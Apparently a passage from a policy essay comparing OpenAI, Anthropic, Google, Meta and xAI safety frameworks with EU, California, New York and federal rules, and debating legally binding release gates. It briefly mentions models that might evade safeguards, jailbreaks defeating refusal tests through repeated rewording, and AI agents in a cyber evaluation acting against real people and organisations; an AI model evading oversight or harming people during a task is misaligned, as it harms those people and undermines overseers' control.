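| OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI | OpenAI and outsiders it invites | At High, no release until the safeguards suffice; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic | Anthropic and outsiders it invites | Disclosure; a delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a trust |
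| Google, version 3.1 | Google | Google and outsiders it invites | No general release until a safety case is approved | An internal governance body |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, following the Code's method | The developer and, in most cases, independent evaluators | No release, or restriction or withdrawal, until the risk is acceptable | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | Nobody; the Attorney General can sue for penalties |
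| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer | Much as in California | Nobody; the state can seek penalties |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company, with an outside auditor | Nothing enforceable | Nobody with legal power to do so |

### OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk

OpenAI promises not to release a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no figure for how unlikely such harm must be. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

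The previous version of OpenAI's policy sounded stricter. The company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Some experts praised the new version's clearer categories and its attention to models that might evade safeguards, but the change worried others.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. OpenAI says the group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening the protection. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, a board committee oversees the decision, and no one outside the company has a vote.

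OpenAI's rule for Critical models has the strongest wording of the three companies' policies. It requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides when the halt ends. OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra, and the release began two days after OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards it required at that level. This can be consistent with the policy, but it was much milder than "halt" suggests.

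AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlights a clause in the framework that allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. The public announcement is useful because critics could then contest the decision, but OpenAI would still judge whether its rival's safeguards were comparable.

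In August OpenAI began to rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as background. The company also paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

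By November OpenAI had added more safety reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. The company now also uses safety cases and trains its frontier models without live internet access. The earlier reviews make sense after the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any customer could use the models involved. It is less clear who decides whether a model moves on, because OpenAI writes only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations.

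### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a clearer rule. According to PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force shortly before Claude Opus 4 came out, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable.

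Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, calls this version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is coherent, but it applies equally to every other developer, and if they all accepted it, none of them would pause.

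Two promises to delay remain in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

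In the most likely situation, which is neither of these, several rivals are close behind and some are less careful. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though it says it "would strongly consider pausing".

Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. Neither promise would apply if a red team broke the biology classifiers on a model that could help an amateur make a weapon but fell below the research threshold. Anthropic plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust" as its first Constitutional Classifiers and expects to meet its own industry standard for such weapons, but does not guarantee it. It must report or correct any departure from the practices it has described. The policy's table of thresholds has no entry for hacking, the danger that led the government to order Claude Fable 5 off the market.

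The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rival models already make possible. This extra check is sensible because that argument, known as the marginal risk argument, is otherwise easy to abuse.

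Anthropic's policy now gives outsiders more information in place of the old pledge. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and have an outside reviewer comment publicly when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. An early example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). After seeing extensive private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

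Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the determination on what the company expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A system card dated the previous day says that Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold. The two promises to delay still depend on what competitors do. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

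Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to release and relies instead on arguments it finds reasonable itself. He prefers an open admission of this to a promise that the company would have broken quietly. That is fair, and a company can rewrite a voluntary pledge before it becomes inconvenient. But employees and critics have lost definite wording they could point to, and now mostly get reports instead.

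Anthropic later slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that this delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) describes the step in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the step.

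The six-week delay weakens Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, at least for short pauses. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Anthropic still accepted the delay. A year-long pause would be a harder test. No one outside the company could have required even the six-week delay.

### Google, Meta and xAI

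When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google develops safeguards and a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy because a rejected safety case rules out general release, but an internal body decides what level of risk is acceptable.

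In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) updated an earlier post to announce tracked capability levels, a new kind of threshold in some fields. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes these levels but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 required Meta to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes the company had identified, and to withhold a model that would give significant help but not uniquely enable one. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold for stopping development depend on what rivals' models can do. If a rival's model can already enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model doesn't meet that threshold, however dangerous both are.

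xAI did what the others avoided and published a number. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model was acceptable for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. An outsider can check a rule like this, but the number is only as good as the test behind it. If xAI used a fixed list of simple prompts, a model could pass and still fall to the first person who tried a jailbreak. And if each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, someone who reworded a question 20 times would get an answer about 64% of the time.

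### The European rule against proceeding

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack and to reduce "systemic risks". The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

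The Code requires signatories to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaks and hostile retraining as examples of such pressure. Signatories must also consider how they release the model, so an open-weight developer cannot rely on refusals that a user can train away.

Under the Code, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them and leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak tests, changes in the model's situation and safeguards that work less well than expected. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be. In the earlier toy calculation, 30% more attackers were enough to use up a margin of 20 units of harm below a limit of 100.

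If the risk is not acceptable, or soon will not be, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead. Independent outsiders must normally take part in the evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Of all the texts in the table, this text comes closest to a complete release gate.

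The Code already applied to OpenAI in April 2026, when the company released GPT-5.5 with a repair that the AI Security Institute could not verify. OpenAI must have judged the remaining risk acceptable. The European Commission could not enforce the rules on these models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

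Europe does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. The Commission can act only after it has found a problem, and the developer's judgement stands until then. This avoids long queues for approval, but a dangerous jailbreak may spread faster than an investigation. Acting after release also does little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### California and New York

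California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how they set thresholds, judge whether safeguards are adequate before release, and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

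SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which makes some voluntary promises legally binding. If a developer promises in its framework to withhold a model until a safety case is approved, but releases it without that approval, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But SB 53 doesn't specify what developers must promise in their frameworks. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers under the law have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

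This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that counts legally. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for starting this practice and says its compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. A separate document can be an honest way to deal with different legal definitions, but it also means readers cannot assume that a state will enforce a company's best-known promise.

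New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The final version concentrates on published frameworks and incident reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than in California, and a new state office will oversee them. The ban would have created a real duty to stop, but courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, probably after the harm had occurred.

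### Federal agreements and orders

The US government has relied more on cooperation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

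An executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI is part of the background to Anthropic's promise to give government testers earlier access to its models. Ten days later, officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn used an export control, which suggests that they had no direct power to stop an unsafe release. A government without a rule written for the purpose can still force a model off the market, but only by using a law designed for something else.

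### Should a failed test stop a release by law?

The first argument for a binding gate is that the people who judge whether a model is safe enough have a conflict of interest, because their company loses money and falls behind its rivals when they say no. Even if they are sincere, they may interpret a doubtful result in the model's favor. Anthropic's policy provides a small example. The company set a goal of building a method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal in October 2026, ahead of schedule, after comparing its automated system with its own bounties. The claim may well be right, but Anthropic also ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

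Competition makes this worse, as both developers and their critics acknowledge. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge amounts to an argument for a law, because careful developers aren't put at a disadvantage when their competitors must follow the same rule. In its policy, Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

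Opponents can reply that the tests are not good enough to carry legal force. The number of successful attacks depends on the attacker, the time allowed and the grader, so a pass mark written into law might reflect the testing method more than the danger. The thresholds are also unstable. Anthropic later acknowledged that its original version 3.0 wording about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer to either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The company admits that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised it in April and again in July, faster than a legislature could have.

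Government specialists also regard standards as unfinished. On 12 October the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them. Testing can itself do harm. In one of the institute's own cyber evaluations, AI agents acted against real people and organisations, so a law requiring more such tests would have to regulate the testers as well.

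A delay also harms people who would have used the model for good purposes. Security teams may lose a tool for repairing software, and scientists may wait longer for useful help. If foreign or open-weight models of similar ability remain available, attackers lose less than defenders do. These harms are a strong objection to a long ban on a model with many close substitutes, but a weak objection to a delay of a week or two to confirm that a fix to the safeguards works.

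The most serious objection is that an official who can block a model may do so to punish a company or to please its competitors. The Fable 5 order showed how little explanation a government might give. A published standard, written reasons, a deadline for the decision and a quick appeal would reduce this danger but not remove it, because any standard flexible enough to cover new kinds of attack leaves the regulator some discretion.

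A legislature could start by regulating procedure, without setting a fixed success rate in law. It could require that a developer state its pass mark before testing, that an independent team attack the final version, and that the developer not release the model until that team has checked the repairs. These requirements would catch some clear failures, such as a test on a misconfigured system, even though no one can calculate the exact risk. A company could still choose a weak pass mark, so a regulator would also need the power to reject it.

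Amodei now supports stronger requirements. In his November essay he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for regulators who could block commercial releases and even internal training when they judged the risk unacceptable. But Calvin criticizes Anthropic over a draft bill it shared with Congress, which he says would override significant parts of state law and set "an enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz considers the bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and does not think it is clearly better than no bill.

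Much of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the company can keep selling it while experts argue over a jailbreak. But a company that has to prove its safeguards hold may never be able to, because the AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.
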